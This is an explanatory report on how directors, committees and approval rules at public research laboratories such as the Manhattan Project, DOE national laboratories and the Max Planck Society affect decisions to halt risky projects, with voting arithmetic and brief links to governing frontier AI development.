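# How the leadership structure of public research laboratories affects their willingness to halt risky projects

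## What a public laboratory is, who runs it, and what counts as a halt

Public research laboratories are research organisations that governments own or mainly fund. They include weapons laboratories, particle accelerators and medical institutes, and some of their projects have endangered people, occasionally including people with no connection to the laboratory. Some laboratories have a director who can begin or end a project alone, while others need a board or committee to agree first. People have long asked whether this difference affects how often laboratories stop dangerous work, but there is little systematic evidence. The question matters to any government that plans to build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) in its own laboratory.

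A public laboratory is a research organisation that a government owns or mainly funds, even if a contractor or a society runs it. This definition includes the American laboratories "operated by or managed for" the federal government that Mark and Levine (1984) studied in *The Management of Research Institutions*. It also includes the Max Planck Society, which runs many of Germany's basic research institutes. The society is legally a private association, but it has depended largely on public grants from the beginning, as the historians Balcar and Renn note in *Das Ringen um die Steuerbarkeit der MPG*.

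A laboratory's sponsor is the ministry, agency or head of government that pays for it and can overrule it. Mark and Levine counted keeping "a certain necessary distance" between laboratory and sponsor among the standing problems of research management. A closely involved sponsor can stop a project that the laboratory wants to continue, but it can also insist on continuing one that the laboratory would rather drop.

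### The contractor-operated laboratory

The US Department of Energy supports 17 national laboratories, most of them run by contractors, according to the American Institute of Physics guide *DOE National Laboratories*. This arrangement began in the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build an atomic bomb. *Historical perspective*, an archived account of the model, describes how the government owned the site, buildings and equipment at what is now Los Alamos National Laboratory, while the University of California supplied the employees and managers. The arrangement was attractive partly because many federal restrictions on pay and hiring do not bind contractors. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* reports that people believed then, as they do now, that the government's inflexibility made it hard to recruit and keep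 scientists.

Congress carried the model into peacetime with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. According to the DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*, the government now sets the research objectives and keeps controls over security, safety and public money, while the contractor handles daily operations. The operators listed by the laboratory directors' council (NLDC, 2021) include a company, Triad National Security, which runs Los Alamos; Princeton University, which runs a plasma physics laboratory; and the government itself, which runs the National Energy Technology Laboratory.

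A director in this system works for the contractor, which works for the Department of Energy. After reviews of the contractor's performance, the Secretary of Energy decides whether to extend the contract or open it to competition. At least every five years, the Department also reviews whether it still needs the laboratory. Many DOE Office of Science contracts run for five years and let the contractor earn further years. So a director who stops work for safety has to think about how the Department will grade the lost time. The Department could treat it as good management or as a missed target, and the contract model by itself doesn't determine which.

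### Directors, committees and defaults

In a single-director laboratory, one person can start or stop work without anyone else's vote. In a committee-governed laboratory, starting or stopping major work needs the agreement of several people. Many more people can have the power to stop work than to start it. Under a rule called stop-work authority, for example, any worker can stop a task they think is dangerous, even in a laboratory where only the director can launch a programme.

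Whether a project is halted depends on how many people decide, but also a good deal on the default, which is what happens to the project if they cannot agree. Suppose four people split evenly over a risky experiment. The split ends the experiment if it needs a new majority every year to continue, but leaves it running if a majority is needed to stop it. The default also matters under a single director, who has no one to deadlock with but may hesitate or put the decision off.

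A project's written default can also be the opposite of its default in practice. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the American agency that organised civilian science for the Second World War, wrote its research contracts for short periods such as six months, so on paper the work ended unless somebody renewed it. But both sides understood that an extension would follow if progress warranted it, according to *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022). The Manhattan Project favoured continuing even more strongly. Its commander, General Leslie Groves, signed the minutes of an August 1943 meeting at which the project's senior committee agreed that all work should go ahead "full blast" although gaps remained in the science (Groves, 1943).

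### Three kinds of halt

A halt is any decision to stop work already under way, whether temporarily or permanently. Rejecting a proposal does not count. This exclusion matters for committees because they may do most of their blocking before work begins.

A technical halt happens because the approach will not work, or looks worse than the alternatives. In December 1942 the Manhattan Project was pursuing several ways of producing bomb material, and its leaders cut one of them, separating uranium in centrifuges, back to limited scientific research. Bush (1942), in *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs*, explained that it offered less chance of success than any other method. (Vannevar Bush headed OSRD and chaired the committee over the bomb project.)

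A safety halt is called because the work may hurt people, and one that stops a whole site is also known as a stand-down. In July 2004 the director of Los Alamos suspended nearly all work there, partly because a laser had injured a student's eye and partly because classified disks appeared to be missing.

A halt on principle stops a project because the thing being built should not exist or is no longer needed. Clear examples are scarce, but Total Information Awareness comes close. This was a programme of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to find terrorists by mining a very large database. Critics in Congress and at the American Civil Liberties Union called it an infringement on Americans' privacy, and in 2003 Congress limited the use of its funds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021). Better software would not have answered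 the privacy objection. However, the restriction was partial and came from the legislature that funds DARPA, so it is weak evidence of the agency's own willingness to stop.

A laboratory can be good at one kind of halt and bad at another because each requires something different from the people in charge. Dropping a failing method serves the mission by freeing money and staff for a better one, and the research itself normally produces the evidence that the method is failing. A safety halt delays the mission, and the first person to see the danger may be a technician with little standing. Whether the work stops then depends on whether the warning reaches someone with the power to stop it. Halting on principle means giving up the mission itself, which is usually what the sponsor hired the director to accomplish, and no experiment will show when to do it.

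Los Alamos is the standard example. In *Big Science*, Goldberg (1995) describes how its leaders dropped the plutonium gun design in 1944 and reorganised the laboratory within two weeks, then sped up the work after Germany surrendered, although fear of a German bomb had been a major reason for starting it. The war with Japan continued, so inertia alone does not explain this. But being able to change the design quickly evidently did not make the leaders as ready to reconsider the project itself.

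Formal rules can create the same lopsidedness. Under the U.S. Code's *Advanced Research Projects Agency—Energy* (2017), the director of ARPA-E, an energy research agency modelled on DARPA, approves every new programme and must end those "not achieving the goals of the programs". Danger is not among the listed grounds for ending a programme, and seeking outside advice is optional. The law does not prevent a safety halt, but a director could carry out every listed duty without considering one. Under the rules of the Max Planck Society (2017), by contrast, researchers may have to give up a lawful project if its risks are disproportionate or the researchers cannot contain them.

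### Who can start and stop work at five institutions

The table lists the formal powers at the five institutions that supply most of the evidence. The Manhattan Project row covers late 1942 and 1943, the Bell Laboratories row covers its decades under AT&T, and the other rows cover recent arrangements.

| Institution | Who can start work | Who can stop it | Who must be consulted | Who can overrule |
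|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Groves, within the programme that the Military Policy Committee agreed | Groves and the Committee | James Conant, the Committee's alternate chairman and Groves's close scientific partner | The Top Policy Group; the President |
| US national laboratories | The director, within objectives that the Department of Energy sets | The director; the Department, through its safety controls | The Department office that oversees the laboratory | The Secretary of Energy; Congress, through funding |
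| Max Planck Society | Institute directors and scientists for projects; the Senate for institutes and departments | The responsible scientists or their superiors for projects; the Senate for institutes and departments | Expert sections before an institute opens or closes; scientists should report serious research risks to the ethics committee or a vice president | The President, in urgent matters or where work breaks the law |
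| ARPA (later DARPA) | The office director and agency director, who must both agree | The same two, usually on a programme manager's judgement | Nobody outside the agency; peer review is optional | The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering; Congress, through funding |
| Bell Laboratories | Its own management, within budgets from its corporate owners | Its own management | The AT&T companies that paid for development and used the results | AT&T; regulators only indirectly, through prices and antitrust orders |

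None of these is a pure type. Groves comes closest to a single director, and even he answered to a committee. Bush placed the Military Policy Committee "in general charge" of the bomb programme and Groves, who sat with it, "in executive charge". Above them, a Top Policy Group kept broad authority over policy, according to the history *The Manhattan Project*. In December 1942 the committee decided which production methods would proceed and on what scale, as the minutes signed by Groves (1942) show. Groves acted alone on other matters. He appointed the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer to direct Los Alamos over the objections of the project's other laboratory directors, Goldberg reports, and he skipped the usual pilot plants to save time.

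OSRD mixed the two forms in another way. One of its committees voted on proposals every week, but Bush made the final decisions and could approve urgent requests on the spot. Someone who saw only the weekly meetings would have called it a committee-governed agency.

At the Max Planck Society, who is in charge depends on the level. The Senate, whose members include five ministers or under secretaries, decides whether to open or close institutes and, according to the Society's *Senate* page, whole departments. The Society also says that the President can act alone when a matter is urgent, and that the institutes are autonomous in their research. At the Max Planck Institute for Medical Research, several directors share responsibility and take turns as managing director, according to the institute's *Board of Directors* page, even though the Society follows the Harnack principle of building an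 institute around a chosen scientist. Risky projects can go before an ethics committee, which votes by majority but can only make recommendations.

ARPA, founded in 1958 and renamed DARPA in 1972, has no laboratory of its own. It pays companies, universities and federal laboratories to do the research, so ending a project means ending a contract, and the agency has no workforce that depends on the project's survival. Two officials must agree before ARPA supports or terminates a project, so it would count as committee-governed on a strict reading, though hardly anyone would describe it that way. Day to day, the programme manager's opinion matters most. DARPA's *Structured for innovation* also mentions a visiting scholar, who advises staff on the ethical, legal and societal implications of their work but has no vote.

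Bell Laboratories belonged to AT&T, a private company with a regulated monopoly over most American telephone service. Although it was not a public laboratory, this report includes it for comparison because it was a large, long-lived research organisation whose owner answered to regulators. The division between public and private laboratories was also never very sharp, and AT&T was the first manager of Sandia National Laboratories, one of the government's nuclear weapons laboratories.

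Formal powers only partly determine what happens in a laboratory. Mark and Levine observed that in some of the larger laboratories the best work often happens entirely outside formal organisational channels. Some of the worst work may also happen outside them.

### Four questions for every case

Because the labels fit so loosely, it is more useful to ask the same four questions about each episode: who knew of the danger, who could stop the work, whether the work would continue or stop by default, and what happened. If nobody with authority knew, the problem was missing information, and giving more leaders a vote would not have fixed it. If people with authority knew and could have stopped the work, their incentives and the default need explaining.

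The Manhattan Project is an unusually clear example of leaders who knew about a grave risk and transferred some of it to others without halting work. In his December 1942 report to the Vice President, the Secretary of War and the Army's Chief of Staff, Bush conceded a very slight chance that the plutonium process would destroy all life over a large area of unknown size. The committee could have recommended a halt, and the President could have ordered one, but the default was to continue, and the report urged its recipients to carry the programme forward "vigorously". The committee asked the President to let the government indemnify its contractors against any loss, including deaths, which removed an ordinary reason for a company to refuse the work. As a precaution, it also decided to put the plutonium plant in an isolated area, so that the hazards would fall mainly on the plant's own workers.

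The chain of command may not be to blame for this. The same report warned that Germany might be six months to a year ahead, and a committee of equals might well have chosen the same course given that warning.

That difficulty affects all the cases and makes them weak evidence about leadership. The cases are also few and not a fair sample. Gross and Sampat note that people looking for a wartime model of research usually cite the Manhattan Project, although atomic fission was one of dozens of programmes that OSRD began. They also warn that the participants who wrote the early histories had policy agendas. The record of halts is probably skewed even more towards famous cases, since a quiet decision to abandon a risky experiment may leave only a line in a notebook.

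Laboratories with different leadership structures also differ in almost every other way. The Manhattan Project was a secret military project in wartime, while a Max Planck institute does mostly open, civilian research in peacetime. If one stops work more readily than the other, its leadership is only one of several possible explanations, and five institutions are too few to separate them. Comparing decisions within a single laboratory helps somewhat, because secrecy, mission and era stay roughly fixed. But the leadership structure usually stays fixed too, so such comparisons are more useful for understanding the kinds of halt than the effects of directors and committees. Laboratories that changed their leadership structure while continuing the same work would be the most informative cases, but they are rare.

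## Three views of who is most likely to stop a dangerous project

People who have run or studied dangerous projects disagree about who is most likely to stop one. Some trust a single leader who is accountable for the result. Others prefer a board whose members each judge the danger for themselves and can refuse to continue. Still others think neither arrangement matters much compared with the government that funds the work, the rival it is racing and the momentum of the work. Few of these people were writing specifically about halting projects. Groves was defending how he had built the atomic bomb, and others were explaining how to manage engineers or why accidents happen, so this section partly infers their views on stopping from what they said about authority in general.

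### One accountable leader

Admiral Hyman Rickover, who built the US Navy's nuclear fleet, made the fullest argument for putting one person in charge. He told Congress in 1961 that responsibility "may only reside and inhere in a single individual", according to the American Nuclear Society's *Caught in the Leadership Paradox*. In Rickover's view, a manager can delegate a task but still answers for all of it. In a later speech, *Doing a Job*, Rickover (1982) warned that sharing responsibility easily ends with nobody responsible. He had seen this before the Second World War, when he took over the electrical section of the Navy's Bureau of Ships. Different men were in charge of design, production, maintenance and money, and design mistakes surfaced in production, and production mistakes in maintenance. Rickover put one man in charge of all the work on each type of equipment, so that he knew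 who was responsible when something went wrong.

The same reasoning suggests that a lone director is more likely than a board to halt a dangerous project. A board member who votes to continue shares the blame and can cite the vote afterwards, while a lone director bears all of the blame. A lone director can also act the same afternoon, without calling a meeting. Rickover thought that the person in charge must be able to "kill his own child", and he said he had once asked Congress to end a project that it had funded largely on his word. However, he did so because of technical problems, not safety concerns.

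Groves ran the Manhattan Project on a similar principle. In his 1962 memoir *Now It Can Be Told*, which the blog Isegoria (2025) excerpts, he described the project's basic concept as "always keeping authority and responsibility together". At first he was responsible only for the plants that would make the bomb material. To avoid delays, he and Bush let OSRD's research contracts run out and replaced them with Army contracts, which put the research under him too. The change went so smoothly that some people involved seem not to have noticed when it happened.

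His reason was speed, which helps a leader who wants to stop as much as one who wants to continue, but Groves gave little sign of wanting to stop. In a passage on the use of the bomb, which Isegoria (2025) reproduces in a separate post, he wrote that such decisions "must always be made by only one man", meaning President Truman. Truman had the power to halt the existing plans, and Groves described his decision as one of noninterference with them.

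Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has applied the idea to AI. In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that the US government would take charge of developing superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans) by 2027 or 2028. He wanted a "sane chain of command" over it, rather than control by company chief executives or nonprofit boards. He argued that competing companies might race through the most dangerous period because they would have to coordinate to slow down, whereas a single national project could use some of its lead to work on safety.

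Aschenbrenner gave an example of a choice that the leaders of a government project might face. Their safety measurements look ambiguous, and delaying the next training run by three months would give them more confidence, but intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. He did not say what they should do, and he admitted that he was not confident a government project would be competent to decide. His argument is therefore more about who should decide than about what they would decide. He also relied on courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders to restrain the government, so he believed less in lone authority than his phrase suggests.

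Groves and Rickover differed on how much people in a project should know and say. Groves wrote that each member of the project understood his own part and "nothing more". Staff who know only their own part cannot see a danger that comes from how the parts fit together, so there may be nobody who can warn of it. Rickover had some forty people reporting directly to him, insisted that they describe problems in plain English, and wanted his staff to be able to argue for opposing positions. He also wanted an independent and impartial review of all work, which is close to what defenders of boards ask for, although he said nothing about giving the reviewers a veto.

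If a single accountable leader is the best safeguard, laboratories with a single director should stop dangerous projects sooner than others once a warning reaches the top, and it should usually be possible to trace the halt to a named person. The best evidence against this view would be cases in which directors knew of a grave danger and continued, while boards with the same information stopped. Cases in which directors stopped only after a superior ordered them to would also count against it.

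### A board with a veto

Defenders of boards worry that the person running a project wants it to succeed and may have staked a career on it. They argue that several people who look at the work independently are more likely to notice a danger, and that if each has a veto, a single unconvinced member can stop the work.

Their usual example is the General Advisory Committee, the scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission and, in October 1949, opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. The physicist Herbert York wrote about the committee in an article, *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), and a book, *The Advisors* (1976). York had been the first director of Livermore, a laboratory that opened in 1952 to compete with Los Alamos in designing the hydrogen bomb (Arms Control Wonk, 2011). Yet his article presented the committee's advice as "basically correct", in the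 words of the summary printed with it in Scientific American.

Herbert York stressed how carefully the General Advisory Committee had separated the hydrogen bomb from other nuclear weapons work. Its members did not oppose nuclear weapons in general, and their first recommendation was for more fissionable material (General Advisory Committee, 1949). They also put the chance of producing the hydrogen bomb within five years at better than even, although a lower estimate would have helped their case. In a later interview, the National Security Archive's *Interview with Herbert York*, he called their report "a remarkable document". The committee seems to have judged one project on its merits without becoming hostile to the whole field, as a good board should.

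The example, however, supports a board with a veto less than it seems to, because the committee could only advise, and Truman rejected its advice. Its nine members were also less independent than they appear. York described Oppenheimer as the committee's natural leader as well as its chairman, with great influence on the tone and content of its reports. Many of the members also sat on other advisory committees. Agreement among eight of them (the ninth was in Europe) is less impressive if Oppenheimer swayed the others.

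Board members can be independent of the director and still think alike. *The Evolution of the Decision to Drop the Atomic Bomb* (Tyson, 1990), an undergraduate thesis that draws on declassified files, describes the Interim Committee, which considered how to use the bomb in 1945, as an insulated group of senior policymakers. It attributes "groupthink", the tendency of a close group to suppress its own doubts, to the committee. This is hard to confirm from an archive, because the minutes look much the same whether members agreed for good reasons or were afraid to disagree. Still, groupthink is one reason that adding members to a board may not improve its judgement.

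The question of a veto is still open for AI. *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) lists whether a board's decisions should bind the company as one of the main design choices.

If boards are the better safeguard, laboratories that need several people's approval should stop dangerous work more often than single-director laboratories that receive similar warnings. The difference should be largest where board members have no stake in the project and smaller where the director picks them. Evidence against this view would include boards that approved nearly everything, boards that halted harmless projects about as often as dangerous ones, and cases in which work continued because nobody could gather enough votes to stop it.

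### The sponsor, the rival and the momentum of the work

The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in 1944 after learning that Germany had given up on a bomb. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalled that many of the colleagues who stayed wanted to find out whether the theory was right and put off the question of use until after the test. Others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Most, in his judgement, were content to let other people decide how to use their work. Scientists in a laboratory run by a board could have any of these motives.

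Groves wrote in his memoir that as the project absorbed more money, the government became "increasingly committed to the ultimate use of the bomb". Tyson made the same point, and also argued that the original goal of making and using a bomb shaped the project's organisation, so that the alternatives gradually disappeared. This is plausible, but neither of them could separate the effect of the project's momentum from that of the continuing war with Japan.

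Sociologists have also questioned whether a laboratory's formal structure describes how it is actually run. Charles Thorpe and Steven Shapin, in *Who Was J. Robert Oppenheimer?* (2000), argued that order at Los Alamos depended heavily on Oppenheimer's charisma, which his colleagues recognised and helped to sustain. York's portrait of the 1949 committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, is similar. In both roles he seems to have led by personality as much as by office. This makes it harder to sort institutions by their formal rules. But it doesn't quite show that outside forces decide whether a project stops, because it points to one man's character rather than to the sponsor or the rival.

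Charles Perrow, another sociologist, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents no matter who manages them, because their parts interact in unforeseen ways and trouble spreads faster than people can respond. He thought such systems make contradictory demands on an organisation, since fast-spreading trouble calls for strict central control while unforeseen interactions call for people on the spot who are free to improvise. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested Perrow's theory on the US nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a series of close calls and argued that backup systems sometimes created new dangers. Although both men wrote about accidents rather than decisions to halt projects, their work suggests that whoever has the power to stop a project, whether a director or a board, may not be warned in time to use it.

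If outside forces decide whether a project stops, laboratories with the same sponsor and the same rival should halt projects about equally often, no matter how they are run, and most halts should follow an outside event such as a budget cut, a new law or the end of a war. A laboratory that replaced its director with a board and then halted projects more often, with little else changing, would be strong evidence against this view, as would a laboratory that stopped a project for safety reasons while its sponsor wanted to continue and its rival was ahead.

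This view is too hard to refute because it can explain either outcome. A project that continues after its rival has dropped out can be explained by momentum, and one that stops despite its momentum can be explained by the sponsor's influence. Anyone who wants to test the view has to say beforehand which force they expect to be stronger.

### Five points of disagreement

Defenders of boards expect that requiring more approvals will lead to more halts. Rickover's argument implies the opposite, because each added approver dilutes the blame. Both could be right, depending on whether work continues or stops by default when the approvers disagree. Counting halts would not settle the question, because the count leaves out proposals that a board refuses at the outset.

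**Founders who stop what they began.** Rickover thought that a disciplined manager could stop a project he had started, but founders may find it easier to oppose a project once they no longer run it. In January 1982, just after the government had forced him out at 82, Rickover told Congress that nuclear-powered ships were "a necessary evil" and that he would sink them all. In Atomic Insights' *Admiral Rickover's Final Testimony to Congress*, his former technical director, Ted Rockwell, pointed out that this took up a few philosophical sentences in a 205-page volume, and that Rickover had told the same hearing that civilian reactors could operate safely. Atomic Insights is a pro-nuclear blog with an interest in playing the remark down. But even if Rickover meant exactly what he said, he no longer had a programme to stop. The advisers of 1949, who had all been leaders in major wartime projects,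 also objected from outside the laboratory that would do the work.

**Whether anyone obeys a committee's decision to stop.** Aschenbrenner wrote that the special governance structures of AI laboratories "collapsed the first time they were tested". He was apparently referring to November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. The board had the legal power to dismiss him but could not make the decision last. Defenders of boards can fairly reply that this was a dispute over personnel, and that the 1949 committee never had a veto, so neither episode tests a binding decision to stop a dangerous project. Those who stress outside forces expect such a decision to hold only while the sponsor accepts it. Testing that would require a case in which a board with legal authority rejected a project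 its sponsor wanted.

**Dissent that reaches someone who can act.** A warning can fail to reach the people in charge, or it can reach them and change nothing. Groves's rule that people should know only their own part of the work made the first failure more likely, but the second also happened. In a filmed *Groves interview* (1963), he recalled two men with religious scruples about the bomb. One, a Quaker engineer, kept working after the project's leaders argued with him. Groves attributed later objections by scientists in Chicago partly to their having time for "academic discussions". When each member of a board has a veto, dissenters need to convince only one of them. Rickover's direct reports could raise concerns with him directly, but the outcome then depended on him alone.

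**Outside authority.** Groves wanted the first atomic bomb to fall on Kyoto. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, refused because of the city's history and religious importance, and kept refusing although Groves asked him to reconsider at least half a dozen times. This is a clear case of a superior blocking something the project's leader badly wanted, although it changed the target and did not halt the project. Groves later said he was glad Stimson had refused. Stimson's intervention depended partly on chance. By Groves's account, Stimson happened to ask about the targets when they were meeting on another matter, and insisted on seeing the report before it went to General George Marshall, the Army's Chief of Staff.

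Marshall asked for very little. In Voices of the Manhattan Project's *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, Groves told the writer Stephane Groueff that he sent Marshall no progress report for about eight months after December 1942, and that in Marshall's place he would have required them. Marshall and the others relied on the Military Policy Committee to tell them if things were going badly, but its minutes increasingly recorded decisions Groves had already made. Secrecy also reduced the number of outsiders who could object. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, the president made the hydrogen bomb decision without any public discussion because wartime habits of secrecy had left it to him.

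## How approval rules and personal commitment change the chance of a halt

Defenders of boards and defenders of a single director disagree partly about arithmetic. The economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz worked out that arithmetic in the 1980s for reviewers who are honest but make mistakes. Their model does not cover whether people who launched a project can still judge it fairly once it starts to go wrong. Psychologists have tested this in experiments since the 1970s, with results less clear than the mathematics.

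### One reviewer or several

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two kinds of organisation whose members sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level from the bottom to the top. In a polyarchy, any one unit can accept a project, and a project rejected by one unit can try the next. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) adds committees, in which a fixed number of members must approve.

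Suppose that n reviewers each independently approve a project with probability p. If all must approve, the project passes with probability pⁿ. If one approval is enough, the project fails only when everybody rejects it, so it passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If at least k must approve, the probability that it passes is the sum, for j from k to n, of pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ times the number of ways to choose j reviewers from n.

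Suppose a useful but far from reliable reviewer approves 30% of dangerous projects and 80% of sound ones (these figures are invented). If three such reviewers must all agree, they approve 2.7% of dangerous projects, compared with 21.6% under majority voting and 65.7% when one approval is enough. But requiring all three to agree also means that only 51.2% of sound projects are approved, compared with 89.6% under majority voting and 99.2% when one approval is enough. Of the three rules, only majority voting approves both fewer dangerous projects and more sound ones than a lone reviewer.

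In this model, a three-level chain of command gives the same results as a committee of three that needs unanimity, since each level can reject a project. The chain takes less work because the upper levels never review projects that lower levels have rejected. With the figures above, a dangerous project gets 1.4 reviews on average and a sound one 2.4, while a committee always carries out three. However, the chain takes longer because its members review in turn. Sah and Stiglitz noted that delay can reduce a project's value when competitors are working on the same project. Groves's organisation was not a hierarchy in this sense, because he could go ahead over the objections of people below him.

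### Reversing the vote

The same three people may have to judge a project that is already running. Someone who would approve a dangerous project 30% of the time would vote to stop a dangerous project 70% of the time and a sound project 20% of the time.

| Rule for stopping a running project | Chance of stopping a dangerous project | Chance of stopping a sound project |
|---|---|---|
| One director decides | 70% | 20% |
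| All three members must agree to stop | 34.3% | 0.8% |
| Two of the three must agree to stop | 78.4% | 10.4% |
| Any one of the three can stop it | 97.3% | 48.8% |

Whether a project continues or stops by default when members disagree matters more than the number of people deciding. Every row assumes people of the same ability, yet the board stops about a third of dangerous projects when all members must agree to stop, and nearly all of them when each member has a veto. The lone director comes in between. Adding members widens the gap. A five-member board would stop only 17% of dangerous projects if all members had to agree, but almost all of them if each had a veto, along with two thirds of the sound ones.

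If a project's yearly budget needs a unanimous vote to renew, every board member can veto continuing the project, even if the board's rules never mention halting. This is a strong check, but only if members treat renewal as a real decision and not as routine, as it was for OSRD's contracts.

Warnings also have to get through reviewers. If a technician's warning must go through three supervisors to reach someone who can stop the work, and each supervisor passes on 70% of genuine warnings, only about 34% reach that person. So a long chain of command that blocks many new projects may block warnings just as often. Stop-work authority avoids this problem by letting the technician halt the work directly.

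A single director can also match a strict board by reviewing projects more often. A dangerous project has a 2.7% chance of passing three reviews by a director who judges it afresh each time, the same as its chance of passing one review by three reviewers who must all approve it. But a director who has defended the project at two earlier reviews is unlikely to judge it afresh at the third.

### What a wrong halt costs

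Individual vetoes would end nearly half of the sound projects in the example. A laboratory that lost so much good work would probably change the rule or find a way round it. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how common dangerous projects are and how much harm they do.

Sah and Stiglitz used one ratio, the expected loss from bad projects divided by the expected gain from good ones. They showed that the higher the ratio, the more approvals an organisation should require. A larger committee should also require more approvals, but the number should rise by less than the membership does. Majority voting is best when the ratio is one and reviewers are as likely to reject a good project as to accept a bad one.

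With the three reviewers above, unanimous approval becomes better than majority approval once the ratio passes about two. If one project in ten is dangerous, the ratio reaches two when a dangerous project does 18 times as much harm as a sound one does good. Many laboratory hazards probably do less harm than that, so majority voting would be better for them. A hazard that could kill people outside the laboratory may well do more.

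If a dangerous project does more than about 170 times as much harm as a sound one does good, even requiring unanimous approval is too lax. The laboratory would do better to approve nothing until it finds more accurate reviewers. Sah and Stiglitz exclude this case by assuming that at least one approval rule would be profitable. That assumption suits a company choosing investments, but it is much less safe for a laboratory whose worst outcome is a catastrophe, because the best rule might be to refuse the whole class of work.

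The calculations also assume that each reviewer is equally careful under every rule. Rickover's complaint about shared responsibility was, in effect, that people are less careful when they share a decision. With unanimous approval, each of the three reviewers would have to approve 67% of dangerous projects, instead of 30%, before they did worse than one careful director. Under majority voting, just over 36% would be enough. Rickover's objection is therefore much stronger against a board that decides by majority than against one in which every member must consent.

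### Reviewers who think alike

Extra reviewers help more when they make different mistakes. Suppose the three reviewers share the same judgement half the time, perhaps because they all relied on the same safety report, and otherwise judge independently. The chance that a dangerous project wins unanimous approval is then half of 30% plus half of 2.7%, or about 16%. This is about six times the 2.7% chance with fully independent reviewers, but still lower than the 30% chance with one reviewer.

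Adding reviewers would hardly help, because half the time they would all act as one person, so the chance could never fall below 15%. A second source of information would help more than a fourth reviewer who reads the same report.

Members of a laboratory's board are likely to have the same information, because they often trained in the same field and the project's own staff usually write the documents they read. A dominant chairman can have a similar effect, which is the worry about Oppenheimer's influence on the General Advisory Committee in 1949.

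This arithmetic leaves out the benefits of discussion. One member may have noticed a hazard that the others missed, and telling them improves their judgement as well as making it more alike. Sah and Stiglitz assumed that members exchange only a yes or a no, so their model cannot be used to weigh that benefit against the loss of independence. A board could keep some of the benefit and some of the independence by having members write down their votes before they talk.

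### A test on mutual funds

The model is hard to test because few organisations keep records of the projects they turned down. *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (Csaszar, 2012) avoids this problem by studying mutual funds, which pool investors' money to buy stocks and must regularly disclose their holdings. If a fund could have bought a stock but didn't, the stock counts as a rejected project, and its later return shows whether the rejection was a mistake.

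The study covered 609 American funds and 153,457 decisions to buy stocks between late 2004 and early 2007. Of these funds, 324 had a single manager, 233 had several managers who decided together, and 52 had several managers who each bought stocks independently. Csaszar took these structures from analysts' descriptions and assumed that co-managers needed consensus unless the description indicated otherwise. Because the funds had different stocks to choose from, he compared each fund's mistakes with those of 100,000 random portfolios drawn from the stocks it could have bought.

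As the model predicted, funds whose managers bought independently acquired roughly 30 to 50% more stocks than funds that needed consensus, missing fewer good stocks but buying more bad ones. Funds with a single manager fell in between, also as predicted, but the differences were too small to rule out chance. No structure was better overall, because the two kinds of mistake cost a fund the same and their total was about what random picking would produce.

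Decisions to sell are the closest thing in the study to a halt, and structure had no significant effect on either kind of mistake in those decisions. Fund managers told Csaszar that they deliberate over what to buy, but that selling is semi-automatic. Taxes or the need for cash may force a sale, or a stop-loss order may sell a stock once its price falls to a level the manager chose. So the best evidence that approval rules matter comes from decisions to start, and the same data don't show an effect on decisions to stop.

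This might mean that who is in charge matters less when a laboratory sets its stopping conditions in advance, for example by agreeing that an experiment ends when radiation reaches a certain level. But many dangers have no such measure. A fund also learns within a few months whether a stock was a mistake, while a laboratory that stops a risky project may never learn whether the project would have hurt anyone.

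Csaszar also observed each fund's structure at only one date, and the funds had chosen their own structures, so some unmeasured difference between them could explain the results. He argued that such a difference would probably have affected sales too. Structure explained only a tiny part of the variation in mistakes, which is unsurprising because stock returns are so unpredictable. He excluded the few funds with intermediate rules, so his results do not cover majority voting.

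### When anyone can go ahead

Few laboratories let individual staff members launch dangerous projects on their own, but when several laboratories can run the same experiment, it happens if just one of them decides to. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) modelled this situation mathematically in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, everyone wants the common good, but each person estimates an initiative's value with some random error and goes ahead if their own estimate is positive.

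Suppose the initiative is harmful, with a true value one standard deviation of the error in people's estimates below zero. Each person then has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it worthwhile. The chance that at least one person makes this mistake is about 50% with four people and 58% with five. The harm comes from letting the most optimistic person decide, even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased. It becomes more likely as more people gain the ability to act.

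Bostrom and colleagues gave Rotblat as a possible example. In 1939, five years before he left Los Alamos, he realised that uranium fission could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. At first he decided to tell nobody, though he assumed, correctly, that other scientists were doing similar experiments. After war broke out, he confided in his colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues wrote that this started Britain's atomic bomb project, and that it was perhaps too soon to tell whether he was wrong to do it.

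If any one person can veto an initiative, the problem is reversed, because the most pessimistic person decides and worthwhile initiatives are blocked too often. Bostrom and colleagues found that a majority vote among those able to act would come close to the best attainable result. Leaving the decision to one arbitrary member, such as the tallest, would also remove the group's bias towards or against action, but nothing would correct that person's own mistakes. Removing this bias is a better argument for a single director than speed, but it supports majority voting at least as well. It also counts against individual vetoes, unless a wrong approval would do so much more harm than a wrong refusal that the extra caution is justified.

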